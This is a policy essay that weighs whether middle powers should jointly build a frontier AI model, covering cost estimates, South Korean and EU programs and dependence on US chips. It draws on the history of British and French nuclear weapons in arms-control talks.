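The largest expense is computing power. Leicht guesses that the project would need about as much as one major American lab has already scheduled. It would need less for serving customers, since it would have few at first, but perhaps more for experiments. He estimates this at no fewer than 3 million Nvidia chips of the recent Blackwell generation, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. The cost works out at $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including the data center. That is more than the big American firms pay, because the project would have little experience building data centers and would be competing with those firms for chips.

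Of the $65 billion for staff, seven founders would share $2.5 billion, about 150 senior researchers would get $10 billion, and a technical staff of 3,000 would cost $40 billion, or roughly $3.3 million each per year. At least another $10 billion would compensate recruits for the shares they gave up by leaving American labs. Leicht wants most of the engineers to come from those labs because they would bring unpublished methods with them, which he calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". The money for acquisitions would buy about half of the middle powers' AI sector, including teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere.

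Political support takes up about a sixth of the budget. Leicht describes it as "a package of bribes": cheaper electricity for industry, payments to regions that host data centers, and direct payments to people the project harms. He thinks governments would need this because voters may turn against AI, and members may try to leave, long before the project produces a model.

The figure for chips and data centers looks plausible beside what American developers spend. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions, puts announced spending on OpenAI's Stargate data centers at more than $100 billion a year. Leicht's project would spend about $70 billion to $75 billion a year on the equivalent. The memo puts all American companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at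 more than $300 billion, and spending has risen since. But much of that capacity serves customers around the world, which the project would not have to do at first. The $25 billion allowance for rented computing power is tighter. By Leicht's account, Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster, so the allowance would cover a similar one for twenty months.

The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. American labs will add computing power beyond what they have scheduled, as Leicht assumes, and he expects governments to keep subsidizing the company once it has a model. Delays would add to the cost. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. The project would need the equivalent of fifty or sixty such sites, so at that rate a year's delay to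 all of them would cost $25 billion to $30 billion.

Abecassis and colleagues give much lower figures, but only for a single training run and a single computing cluster. They project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $480 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of a leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These projections extrapolate past growth, and the memo's notes cite one forecaster who expects clusters to cost hundreds of billions by 2028 and another who expects $10 billion to $100 billion. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier also has to pay for researchers, experiments, failed runs and the next cluster. Abecassis and colleagues accept this and conclude that probably no middle power could sustain a frontier program alone without something like a wartime economy.

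### What governments are paying now

South Korea has tried to build a leading model on a national budget and has already had to change its plan. In June 2025 the government launched a competition to produce a domestic model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's best (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). By August 2026 three teams remained: LG AI Research with K-EXAONE 2.0, SK Telecom with A.X K2, and the startup Upstage with Solar Open2. The government had dropped a fourth team, Motif, despite its strong results on global benchmarks (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

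The state was supporting each remaining team with about 1,000 chips, which would cost 40 billion won (about $30 million) to rent for six months, according to a Korean news report, 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. It also reports that the four teams in the latest round averaged 22.5 out of 40 on the benchmark tests, with none scoring above 30. Those scores can't be converted into a percentage of the best model's performance, but they give little reason to think the teams reached 95%.

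Officials then concluded that Claude Mythos had changed the competition, and that giving several companies a few chips each would not be enough to keep up. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the government will instead invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in a single pooled effort, which participating companies must match. Of the public money, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data. The aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. Since those models come from fast followers, the "frontier AI project" would create another fast follower if it succeeded.

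Its public spending on chips comes to about 1 percent of what Leicht would spend on chips and data centers. That money is part of a much larger AI budget. President Lee Jae-myung promised parliament 21.3 trillion won for AI and related industrial projects in 2027, nearly twice the 2026 amount, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea's Lee vows to make bold AI investment* (2026). Stan (2026), in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*, converts that to about $16 billion and lists the money for the model separately. The government has chosen to spend most of its AI budget on things other than the model.

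The ministers' reasons for building have little to do with diplomacy. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, cited cybersecurity threats and problems that humanity has not been able to solve, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that the first project had also been meant to reach the frontier, but that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". South Korea plans to start in March 2027, so it has to aim at models that nobody has seen yet.

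The European Union has committed more money, but to computing power rather than a particular model. Abecassis and colleagues count over €20 billion in commitments, including plans for five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If all five sites worked on one model, half a million chips would be a sixth of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. A shorter article making the same case, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, acknowledges that the capacity may end up in "fragmented national silos". Leicht complains that the European Commission has already watered down both the gigafactories and its frontier AI initiative until they are no longer ambitious.

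Canada's planned stake of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere is smaller still. None of the three countries is paying for a frontier program, so any influence these programs give them in negotiations will have to come from models some way behind the best.

### Whether second place counts

Leicht argues that fast followers are inadequate if Washington locks down the frontier and unnecessary if it does not. He also expects them to fall further behind in a lockdown. They keep up partly through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, and partly by observing what the best models can do. They can do neither with a model they are not allowed to use. Meanwhile, the leading labs would have the best AI agents to help them build the next model.

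That argument leaves out the many possibilities between full access and none. The June order lasted eighteen days and covered two models. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, points out that suppliers can also restrict access partially, for instance by capping a customer's usage or slowing the model's responses. A hospital or tax office could get through a few weeks of such restrictions with a weaker domestic model, and might not notice the difference for much of its work.

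Leicht's *Import Imperatives* makes room for such a fallback, though it treats a total cut-off as a remote possibility. It separates three risks to a country that imports AI: suppliers might raise prices, ration supply when computing power is short, or cut the country off. Being able to switch suppliers deals with the first, and a wide spread of data centers helps with the second. For the third, Leicht suggests that European allies might keep a company like Mistral going as a joint reserve. *The Moonshot* rejects fast followers because it assumes that having the very best model is decisive. Where the best model is better but not decisive, Leicht's own earlier advice seems sounder.

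He does warn there that a national champion can do harm by failing slowly. Ministers who have invested a few hundred million in one will be tempted to wait another year rather than admit the money was wasted, and may push public offices to use its inferior product. South Korea is a partial exception. Its government admitted within about fifteen months that the original target was slipping, but it is keeping the old project alongside the new one.

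*Against Comparative Advantage* makes the case for state-backed labs that improve on the best open models without trying to match the American leaders. Its author wrote it to see how strong that case could be, after their taskforce had decided that a "BritGPT" would be a poor use of public money. Governments would still prioritise access to the leaders' models and keep the domestic model as an "always-on fallback". They could not rely only on other people's open models, because companies may stop releasing their best work and Chinese models carry security risks.

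The essay's main precedent is the South Korean steelmaker POSCO. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against making steel, because it had no iron ore and neighboring Japan was the world's most efficient producer. By 1981 the Bank was calling POSCO the most efficient in the world. This is a good reason not to assume that today's weakness is permanent. But POSCO is a single success chosen with hindsight, and a steel mill is still useful if it takes ten years to become competitive, whereas a language model that took that long would face entirely different competition.

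Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle powers pool their resources for a more ambitious program. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so several countries that split the cost would each save a lot. Each country can then run the model on its own computers and pay in proportion to its use. Abecassis and colleagues also hope to bring researchers home, noting that 87 of the 100 most cited in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That number includes people born in Canada or France who now work in California, and the partnership would have to persuade them to move.

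The memo and *The Moonshot* disagree about whether the project would be worth doing if it fell short. Leicht says it would not. Abecassis and colleagues say the investment is "not all-or-nothing", because the members would still have trained people, collected data and built computing capacity. They agree with Leicht that only a model competitive with the frontier would free the members from dependence. But they think the partnership could have "meaningful influence" without leading, and that its models would be "valuable cards" in negotiations.

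The case for influence is much weaker than the case for supply. A government with a tolerable fallback can turn down a bad offer from an American supplier, which gives it some leverage over the price and terms of access. But the fallback gives neither Washington nor Beijing a reason to limit its own models. For that, the weaker model would have to do something they wanted stopped, as the Chinese model did when it reproduced Fable's security findings. Abecassis and colleagues do not explain what another government would concede in return for their cards.

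### Dependence on American chips

A middle power that builds a model to influence Washington will almost certainly use hardware that Washington can withhold. South Korea is spending more than four-fifths of the public money in its project on Nvidia chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that their plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it from American companies. The engineers in Leicht's plan would also start out using American AI agents to write their code, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for building rival ones.

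Leicht thinks the United States would probably try to block allies from buying the chips. An administration that restricts exports of frontier models has little reason to sell allies the means of making their own, and controlling chips is easy when one American firm dominates the supply. The same administration has been willing to sell chips to China, partly for fear that a ban would speed up China's own chip industry. That fear applies less to allies, who are not close to having such an industry, so the United States might refuse them chips while selling to China.

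The coalition's answer would be the "coercion shield" described earlier, its threat to withhold chipmaking supplies. Leicht gives several reasons why it might work when similar threats from the Netherlands alone would not. Many countries would make the threat together, and it would frighten Nvidia, which depends directly on those supplies and has more influence in Washington than Anthropic does. The demand would also be small, since the coalition would only be asking America to keep selling. The Americans might well agree if they did not expect the project to succeed.

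*Against Comparative Advantage* is sceptical of such threats in general. A country can use a chokepoint only if it can withstand American retaliation, which can extend beyond chips to trade or defense. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington some control over them. Coalition members that rely on American troops would find it hard to hold out for long, and Leicht expects Washington to tempt them away one at a time with investment in data centers or exemptions from export controls.

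A ban on chip sales would be less sudden than the June order. Anthropic could switch off its models for everyone the same evening, but chips already installed in Lyon or Montreal would keep working, as would any model trained on them. The project would be most vulnerable during the four years of building, while it was still waiting for chips.

### Other sources of leverage

Some countries could use those threats without building a model. Chatham House researchers recommend that states with suitable industries specialize until they are indispensable in one part of the supply chain. This costs less than a frontier program for a country that already has the industry, but a new position takes a long time to build. Taiwan's investments in semiconductors, which Winter-Levy and co-authors cite as a successful bet, go back to the early 1980s. Using the position can also damage the country's own economy.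 In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht describes restricting ASML's exports as a "desperation move" that might not be in the economic interest of the Netherlands or the EU. The threat probably works best if Washington has to take it into account but the Dutch never have to carry it out.

More countries could bargain with access to their markets. Developers need revenue to pay for their next models, and Leicht notes in the same essay that regulation across large parts of the world could slow that revenue. But it would also slow the regulating countries' own use of AI, and Abecassis and colleagues warn that states which hold back may fall behind economically and militarily. A less harmful option is to bargain as a large customer. *Import Imperatives* recommends national agreements with several developers that would guarantee supply to government and industry and set conditions for it. Such agreements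 could get a government better access at modest cost, but they would be unlikely to change what developers build.

Expertise in testing models is probably the cheapest way to gain influence, though Britain's AI Security Institute has gained more influence over developers than over governments.

Several states acting together could get more from all these advantages. Forethought, a research group, argues that the United States needs its allies' help to beat China, and that they should give it in exchange for continued access to frontier AI and other new technology. The bargain is attractive because the allies would be offering things they already have. It is less useful to a government that wants to slow the race, because that government would get access by helping one side win. Joint action also has the same weakness as Leicht's coalition, which is that each member does better by making a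 private deal while the others hold firm.

### When building would make sense

Whether any of these does better than building depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and co-authors sort the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the frontier premium, the gap between the best models and the cheap ones. In their Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. The table below matches their names for the other scenarios to the remaining combinations, and its last column is an inference about what each would mean for a state considering building.

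| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Building compared with the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | A frontier model would be very valuable but almost out of reach; supply-chain positions do better |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | The best conditions for a pooled frontier program; access deals are the cheaper option |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Rapid adoption does better; a modest fallback may be worth having |
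| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Adoption does better; one more model adds little |

In Chokepoint World, a small group of developers has systems that others cannot copy, and the United States has the means and motive to restrict access to them. Leicht designed his project for a future close to this one. But a coalition starting from nothing would have to catch up with a frontier that advances faster every year, while relying on chips from the United States. Winter-Levy and co-authors suggest that the best option for some middle powers is a place in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

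Countries have less reason to build a frontier model when open models are close behind. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, observes that open models have repeatedly closed most of the distance to the frontier within months. It concludes that countries other than the United States and China can get sufficient AI without a frontier model of their own. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) likewise advises middle powers to compete at using frontier AI in their governments and economies. A government that followed this advice might become richer and better run, but it would have nothing new to offer in arms control.

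Building looks best when the gap is large and progress is slow, because the coalition would have time to catch up and the result would still be worth having. But that combination may be unusual. Winter-Levy and co-authors note that progress driven mainly by adding computing power may be both rapid and especially favorable to the leading country.

They advise governments that cannot tell which future is coming to keep their options open. Abecassis and colleagues say a partnership would do that, since its data centers would be useful even if AI stopped improving. Leicht's version would deliberately limit members' options. To stop them from defecting, he wants them to hand over most of their money, staff and computing power in advance, with no way to take it back.

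## Did British and French nuclear weapons buy a voice in arms control?

No middle power has brought a frontier AI model to a negotiation, so the nearest evidence on how much influence one would give comes from nuclear weapons. Britain tested its first nuclear weapon in 1952 and France in 1960, and leaders in both countries expected the bomb to raise their standing as well as deter an attack. Britain took part in talks on banning nuclear tests from 1958 to 1963 and again from 1977 to 1980, but France stayed away from both. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their limits on missiles without either country, and the limits did not cover British or French missiles.

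### What the bomb was supposed to buy

The best-known version of the claim came from Aneurin Bevan, a left-winger and the Labour Party's foreign affairs spokesman. He told the party's conference in October 1957 that renouncing the hydrogen bomb unilaterally would send a British foreign secretary "naked into the conference chamber". Supporters of the British deterrent have quoted the line ever since, but Bevan wanted the bomb abolished. He said the question was "the most effective way of getting the damn thing destroyed", treating the British bomb as a bargaining chip.

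Britain's Conservative leaders in the late 1950s and early 1960s meant to keep the bomb and argued that it gave the country influence. Harold Macmillan, prime minister from 1957 to 1963, said in a television interview in February 1958 that the bomb put Britain in the position of a great power and made the Americans give more weight to its views. Alec Douglas-Home, his foreign secretary and later successor, told The Times that Britain had to have a rightful place in "the councils of war and peace", and that this required nuclear power. Baylis's *The UK and the Origins of Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes the remark as evidence of how firmly the party believed in the weapon. The Conservative Party's 1964 election manifesto, *Prosperity with a Purpose*, cited the 1963 test-ban treaty as proof of this influence and argued that if Britain had given up the bomb, "we should have been without influence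 and without voice".

After losing the election, Douglas-Home repeated the point in opposition, telling the Commons in November 1964 that Britain would lose influence "in the international councils of the world" without its deterrent (Hansard, 1964). He spent more of the speech arguing that nobody could predict future alliances and that Britain had twice been left to fight alone. A government that reasons like this will find it hard to trade the weapon for anything, since no concession can protect it against an unknown future.

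Michael Quinlan, the top civil servant at the Ministry of Defence from 1988 to 1992, finds in the Cabinet's papers a wish for a seat in high-level arms-control talks and for influence with the United States. But he notes in *Introduction* that ministers rarely explained how the influence would work. In *The Nuclear Certificate*, an essay accompanying the same papers, the historian Peter Hennessy borrows a phrase from the French writer Raymond Aron, who thought Britain built a hydrogen bomb to obtain a "certificate of grandeur".

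Charles de Gaulle, who became president of France in January 1959, told an audience of officers that November that the defense of France had to be French and that the country needed its own nuclear strike force. He did not present the bomb as a way to join international negotiations. Quinlan found almost no trace in the British papers of de Gaulle's idea that a great nation should never put its ultimate trust in another.

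### Britain in the test-ban talks, 1958 to 1963

Having the bomb did not guarantee that Britain would hear about American proposals. In June 1957 Macmillan learned that Harold Stassen, the American negotiator at disarmament talks in London, had given the Soviet delegation a memorandum on new American policy without telling the British first. Stassen wanted to set an early date for ending the production of nuclear material for weapons. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, Macmillan protested to President Eisenhower that this would leave only two great nuclear powers and deny Britain the strength it was "just beginning to acquire". He added that the United States had more or less promised not to let any agreement harm the British weapons program. Macmillan used Britain's nuclear standing to resist a limit, much as France later resisted strict rules for general-purpose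 AI models when it had Mistral to protect.

The evidence for the claim is stronger in 1958. A conference on ending nuclear tests opened in Geneva on 31 October. Its three members, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, were then the only countries with nuclear weapons. India had no place in the conference, although its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had been the first statesman to propose a halt to testing, in April 1954. Waldegrave (1989), then a minister in the British Foreign Office, tells this history in *The Partial Test-Ban Treaty*, which leaves little doubt that the bomb got Britain its seat.

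Some of what Britain obtained before the conference served its own weapons program. Dulles (1958), in *Telegram Dulte 4 From John Foster Dulles at USUN*, relays a letter in which Macmillan thanked the Americans for accommodating Britain on the date when tests would stop and for assurances about exchanging information. Macmillan insisted that he was not simply protecting the British program. He also thought Washington was announcing the pause too hastily, but Eisenhower announced it the next day. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, record that all three countries fitted in more tests before the pause began.

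The negotiators spent most of the next five years on inspection. Seismographs could detect most underground explosions but could not always tell a small one from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet government wanted a veto over the visits. In Moscow in March 1959, Macmillan suggested to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that inspectors be allowed a small number of visits each year that nobody could veto. Four years later both sides had accepted the principle and were arguing over whether to allow three visits a year or seven. Waldegrave also credits Macmillan with helping to persuade Eisenhower not to resume testing when the first year's pause ended. In early 1960 Macmillan talked Eisenhower out of flatly rejecting a Soviet offer to combine a partial treaty with a pause on small underground tests.

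In 1962 Britain had something the Americans wanted, though it was an island rather than its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had resumed testing the previous September, and President Kennedy wanted to use Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific, for atmospheric tests. In *Letter from Prime Minister Macmillan to President Kennedy, January 5*, Macmillan asked for any announcement to come with "a determined new initiative towards disarmament". The British Embassy then sent the Americans a draft text, and Kennedy used its main paragraphs almost word for word on 8 February in *Joint Statement With the British Government Concerning Nuclear Tests* (Kennedy, 1962). The same day, Macmillan told the Commons about his proposal for another effort to reach agreement with the Soviet Union (Hansard, 1962).

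The island did not give Britain a veto. According to the embassy's memorandum, Macmillan expected people to ask who would make the final decision on testing, and wanted the answer "obscured so far as possible". If pressed, he would say that neither government would stand in the other's way. Less than three weeks after the joint statement, Kennedy wrote in *Letter From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan* that his advisers unanimously favored tests from about 15 April and that he planned to announce them in two days. Macmillan complained of the short notice and asked Kennedy to delay the speech by a day or two and the tests until 3 May. Kennedy spoke one day later than planned, and the tests began on 25 April.

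Macmillan's last intervention probably did the most. On 16 March 1963 he sent Kennedy a 13-page letter urging a new approach to Khrushchev. Waldegrave says it specifically proposed sending a personal envoy to Moscow. In the extracts printed in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the letter, however, the envoy is one of several ideas, and Macmillan qualifies it with "possibly" and "perhaps". On 24 April the two leaders jointly suggested to Khrushchev that they send senior representatives, and the mission that concluded the treaty came out of this correspondence.

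In Moscow that July, the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, mostly followed the lead of his American counterpart, Averell Harriman. A member of Hailsham's delegation called Harriman "the great man of the meeting". Khrushchev would no longer accept any inspections, so within ten days the three governments settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside the others' territory. The United States had first suggested a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959. Macmillan had wanted a ban on all tests and had proposed a quota of inspections, but the treaty included neither. He had more effect on the timing of the negotiations, and on whether Washington persisted with them, than on what the treaty contained.

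The British who took part thought their role had been essential. Douglas-Home said there would have been no treaty if Britain had not been able to intervene. The historian J. P. G. Freeman, whom Waldegrave quotes, thinks the episode was probably the high point of postwar British influence on both superpowers. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy, agreed that the influence was remarkable, given the "relative unimportance" of the British as a military force, "particularly in nuclear weapons". His remark reflects well on British diplomacy, but it weakens the claim that the bomb bought Britain a voice, because he was describing influence that the British arsenal did not explain.

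Most of Macmillan's successes came from persuading an American president. He could do that partly because the two countries were close allies and partly because Washington was divided over a test ban while his own government consistently wanted one. The British bomb helped somewhat, though indirectly. Quinlan notes that nuclear collaboration with the United States resumed in 1958, after British tests in the Pacific had demonstrated technical competence. But the superpowers had strong reasons of their own to want a treaty. Burr and Montford describe Kennedy's fear that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and his particular concern about China. Khrushchev worried about a West German bomb. Hailsham conceded that there would have been no agreement unless both superpowers had basically wanted one.

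At a Ditchley Foundation (1963) conference less than two months after the treaty was signed, several Americans doubted that the deterrent gave Britain any extra influence in Washington. Participants also pointed out that Britain's example encouraged other countries to want nuclear weapons, and the treaty was partly meant to prevent that.

### The same bomb, less influence

British influence faded while Britain still had the bomb, which suggests that the bomb had not been the main source of that influence. Harold Wilson, Labour's prime minister from October 1964, kept the weapons and promised to work for a treaty to stop their spread. In June 1965 his government showed its allies a draft. The Americans objected that it would restrict their plans for a NATO nuclear force with shared ownership, and Britain never presented it in Geneva.

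The United States and the Soviet Union then did most of the negotiating, and Wilson deliberately took a secondary role. He was about to apply again to join the European Economic Community and did not want to offend West Germany, though de Gaulle vetoed the application in November 1967. When Washington and its European allies disagreed that year over who should inspect European nuclear plants, the British tried to keep out of it. Lord Chalfont, their negotiator, later wrote that being "the only other nuclear weapons power" present gave him "a special position", which he used to urge both superpowers towards a treaty. According to Baylis, the historian David Gill concludes that Britain could not influence the superpowers and was unwilling to influence the Europeans.

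West Germany arguably got more attention without a bomb. Both superpowers feared that it would build one, and *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) shows how much of 1960s diplomacy went into preventing that. The United States committed to keeping a large force in Germany more or less permanently. When NATO set up its Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966, West Germany and Italy became permanent members alongside the United States and Britain. West Germany had to forgo nuclear weapons in return, but it had obtained a consultative seat and a security guarantee because it could have built them.

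Britain had no part in the 1974 treaty in which the superpowers limited the size of their underground tests. It rejoined negotiations in October 1977, when the three original parties opened talks on a complete ban. Its presence complicated the talks because Soviet negotiators wanted ten seismic stations on British territory, as many as in each of the much larger countries, and Britain offered one. British officials also worried that a ban would prevent tests they might need for future warheads. The talks stopped in November 1980 without a treaty, more because relations between Washington and Moscow had collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan than because of the seismic stations.

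In 1959 Macmillan urged Eisenhower to take risks for a ban on all tests, and he hoped to use the British bomb to obtain one. By 1987 the bomb had become a reason to oppose a ban. In November of that year the superpowers opened new talks on testing without Britain. Waldegrave welcomed the talks but argued that the West would have to continue underground testing "for the foreseeable future".

### France and the empty chair

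France had a place on the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which began work in Geneva in March 1962, but de Gaulle left it empty. He thought a test ban would do nothing to disarm the superpowers and would only confirm their lead over other countries. No French delegate took part in the work of the committee or its successor until 1979.

France refused to take part in the Moscow talks of 1963 but still affected them. The first Soviet draft would have given France a veto, because the treaty would have taken effect only when France and the three negotiating countries had all ratified it. Harriman and Hailsham rejected this condition because de Gaulle was known to oppose the treaty, so the agreement would have been worthless. The Soviet side eventually dropped it. Kennedy also wrote to de Gaulle offering to discuss nuclear help that might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, but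 de Gaulle declined.

In December 1962, the United States cancelled Skybolt, a missile it had promised to Britain. The Spectator (1962), a London weekly, reported a growing belief in western Europe that de Gaulle's intransigence got better results than Macmillan's cooperation. That was unfair to Macmillan, who persuaded Kennedy that same week to sell Britain Polaris submarine missiles instead. De Gaulle turned down a similar offer.

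Any country can decline to sign a treaty, but refusal usually has little effect on the other parties. French refusal mattered because France was testing nuclear weapons, and it continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974, eleven years after the three signatories had stopped. Its nuclear capability therefore gave France the power to stay out of a rule, but by staying out it gave up any say in how others wrote it.

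Countries without nuclear weapons helped to limit this power. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over fallout in the Pacific. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, but the following year it announced that it would move its tests underground. The lawsuit alone doesn't explain the change, since France had by then learned to test underground. But pressure from two states with no nuclear weapons and no seat in any nuclear negotiation had helped to get a public promise from France.

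### The cut-off date of 1967

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made "nuclear-weapon state" a legal status. Article IX limits it to countries that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had first tested in October 1964. Every other country could join the treaty only by promising not to acquire nuclear weapons. India does not qualify because it first exploded a device in 1974.

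France and China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, though its definition of a nuclear-weapon state had covered them all along. The definition depended on the date of a country's first test, not on whether the country had helped negotiate the treaty or even approved of it. France told the United Nations in 1968 that it would behave as if it had signed, but it had the status without the formal obligations for 24 years.

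Cameron argues that the superpowers used the Non-Proliferation Treaty to contain a spread of power that threatened them both. They wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and it was simplest to recognize the ones that already had them. The other countries accepted a lower status in return for a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue negotiations on disarmament, but the promise included no specific steps or deadline. Recognition as a nuclear power is the clearest benefit that Britain and France ever got from an arms-control agreement because they had the bomb, and France got it without sending a negotiator.

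### Missile limits that left them out

Only the United States and the Soviet Union took part in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969. Their first agreements, in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers on each side and limited defenses against missiles. Soviet negotiators wanted compensation for British and French submarines, and declared that if America's allies had more than nine modern missile submarines, the Soviet Union would be entitled to more of its own. The Americans rejected the claim, and the agreements did not limit British or French forces.

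Britain and France benefited from these talks because Moscow agreed to restrict its missile defenses, and small nuclear forces work only if enough of their missiles can reach their targets. Britain still spent heavily on Chevaline, an improvement to Polaris designed to get through the defenses around Moscow, but it would have faced a much harder problem without the treaty. Neither government was at the talks to ask for the restriction, which the superpowers agreed on for their own reasons.

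A decade later the Soviet Union tried again to have the British and French forces counted, this time in talks with the United States over intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), the missiles that could hit targets across Europe. On 21 December 1982 Yuri Andropov, the new Soviet leader, offered to cut Soviet missiles of this kind in Europe to 162 if NATO deployed none of the American missiles it was preparing to install. He got that number by adding Britain's 64 Polaris missiles, 80 missiles on French submarines and 18 in silos in southern France.

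The American, British and French governments all refused to include British and French missiles in the count. Britain and France said that their weapons were a last resort for national survival and had no place in a negotiation between other countries about a different class of missile. The Americans objected that the Soviet Union would keep 162 missiles while the United States had none. If all 162 were SS-20s, the newest Soviet type, they would carry 486 warheads, three on each missile. The Soviet government eventually dropped the demand, and the 1987 INF treaty did not mention British or French weapons.

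Andropov's offer shows that the British and French deterrents had some value as bargaining chips, since Moscow evidently cared enough about them to base a proposal on their number. But the two countries could have turned that value into leverage only if they had been willing to limit their forces, and they were not. They used their position to keep those forces out of the count. Britain and France thus gained an exemption from arms-control agreements more reliably than they gained a say in what others accepted.

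### How good is the case for influence?

An advocate of the deterrents could fairly reply that influence leaves fewer traces than a treaty clause. According to the National Security Archive, Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, saw a danger of the British tending to "move in on our independence". Such a complaint is better evidence of influence than a letter of thanks. Once Britain had shown that it could build hydrogen bombs, it also gained highly valuable access to American nuclear secrets, and later to Polaris and Trident missiles, on terms that no other ally enjoyed. Quinlan found no sign that Washington ever used this help to extract British cooperation on other matters, such as Vietnam.

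Access is different from influence, however. Doyle, in a thesis on the Trident sale, finds that the Carter and Reagan administrations agreed to supply the missiles only when it suited them, and bargained hard. Quinlan was present in 1979 when a British minister asked Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, what he thought of Britain keeping its nuclear weapons. Brown called it "modestly advantageous", stressing "modestly".

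Political scientists have tried to answer this question by comparing many countries. Scott Sagan argued in 1996 that states sometimes build nuclear weapons for what they symbolize, and used France as an example. That explains why leaders want the bomb, but it does not show that other states treat them differently once they have it. Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo reported in 2009 that nuclear states seem to have more diplomatic influence than otherwise similar countries, though they get into about as many disputes. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that when states use threats to make another state change course, nuclear states succeed no more often than others. The last two results are compatible, since a country might receive more attention without being able to coerce anyone.

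The problem with all such comparisons is that the countries able to build a bomb early were already important. The five recognized nuclear powers are also the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, but the seats cannot have been a reward for the bomb, because Britain, France and China received theirs in 1945, years before any of them had a nuclear weapon. Britain's influence in 1963 likewise owed something to its wartime alliance with the United States and to the remains of an empire that included Christmas Island.

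Good evidence shows that nuclear weapons got Britain into the first test-ban talks and protected both Britain and France from limits they did not want. The case that the weapons also gave them influence over agreements between the superpowers rests heavily on one prime minister over about five years. His successors had a better arsenal but could not match his influence.

### The two arsenals in 2026

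Recent independent estimates suggest that Britain has about 225 warheads and France about 290, compared with several thousand each for the United States and Russia. In 2021, Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 180 to 260, which Burr describes as the first increase by an American ally in years. Burr also traces Britain's original choice of Trident partly to doubts about whether it could rely on the United States. Britain is building four new submarines to carry its Trident missiles from the 2030s, and France is building a new generation of its own submarines.

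Neither Britain nor France has ever traded away a weapon in a treaty with another nuclear power. Both made large cuts after the Cold War, when France dismantled its land-based missiles and Britain retired its nuclear bombs, but they acted unilaterally and asked for nothing specific in return. Both have said they might negotiate one day. President François Mitterrand told the United Nations in 1983 that France could join talks after deep superpower cuts, a settlement on conventional forces and limits on defensive systems. Gordon Brown, Britain's prime minister, said in 2009 that Britain was ready to take part once its arsenal became useful to a broader negotiation. He also said Britain might manage with three submarines rather than four, but it later ordered four. Neither country's conditions for joining talks have come close to being met.

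The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026. Russian officials say any successor would have to take account of British and French weapons, which was roughly the Soviet position in 1972 and 1982.

### What carries over to AI

The experience of 1958 somewhat supports the idea that having a frontier AI program would improve a state's chance of joining talks on limiting such programs. Later history suggests that the chance might not last. The United States and the Soviet Union easily excluded two smaller nuclear powers once they decided that the main problem lay between themselves. Washington and Beijing have already begun talking bilaterally, so a third country with a frontier model might be left out, as Britain was during SALT. It would also depend on Washington for chips, as Britain did for missiles.

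The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest on whether a second-rate capability is worth having. A submarine with 16 missiles can destroy cities however many missiles the Americans have, so Britain did not need to match the leaders. It could also afford to keep its deterrent. Douglas-Home told the Commons in 1964 that the deterrent took 8.4 percent of the defense budget and would take about 5 percent once Polaris was in service. An AI model loses much of its value as better ones appear, and a developer has to keep spending at the leaders' rate to stay level with them. No AI treaty sets a cut-off date for permanent status either, so a country cannot secure that status by reaching the frontier once.

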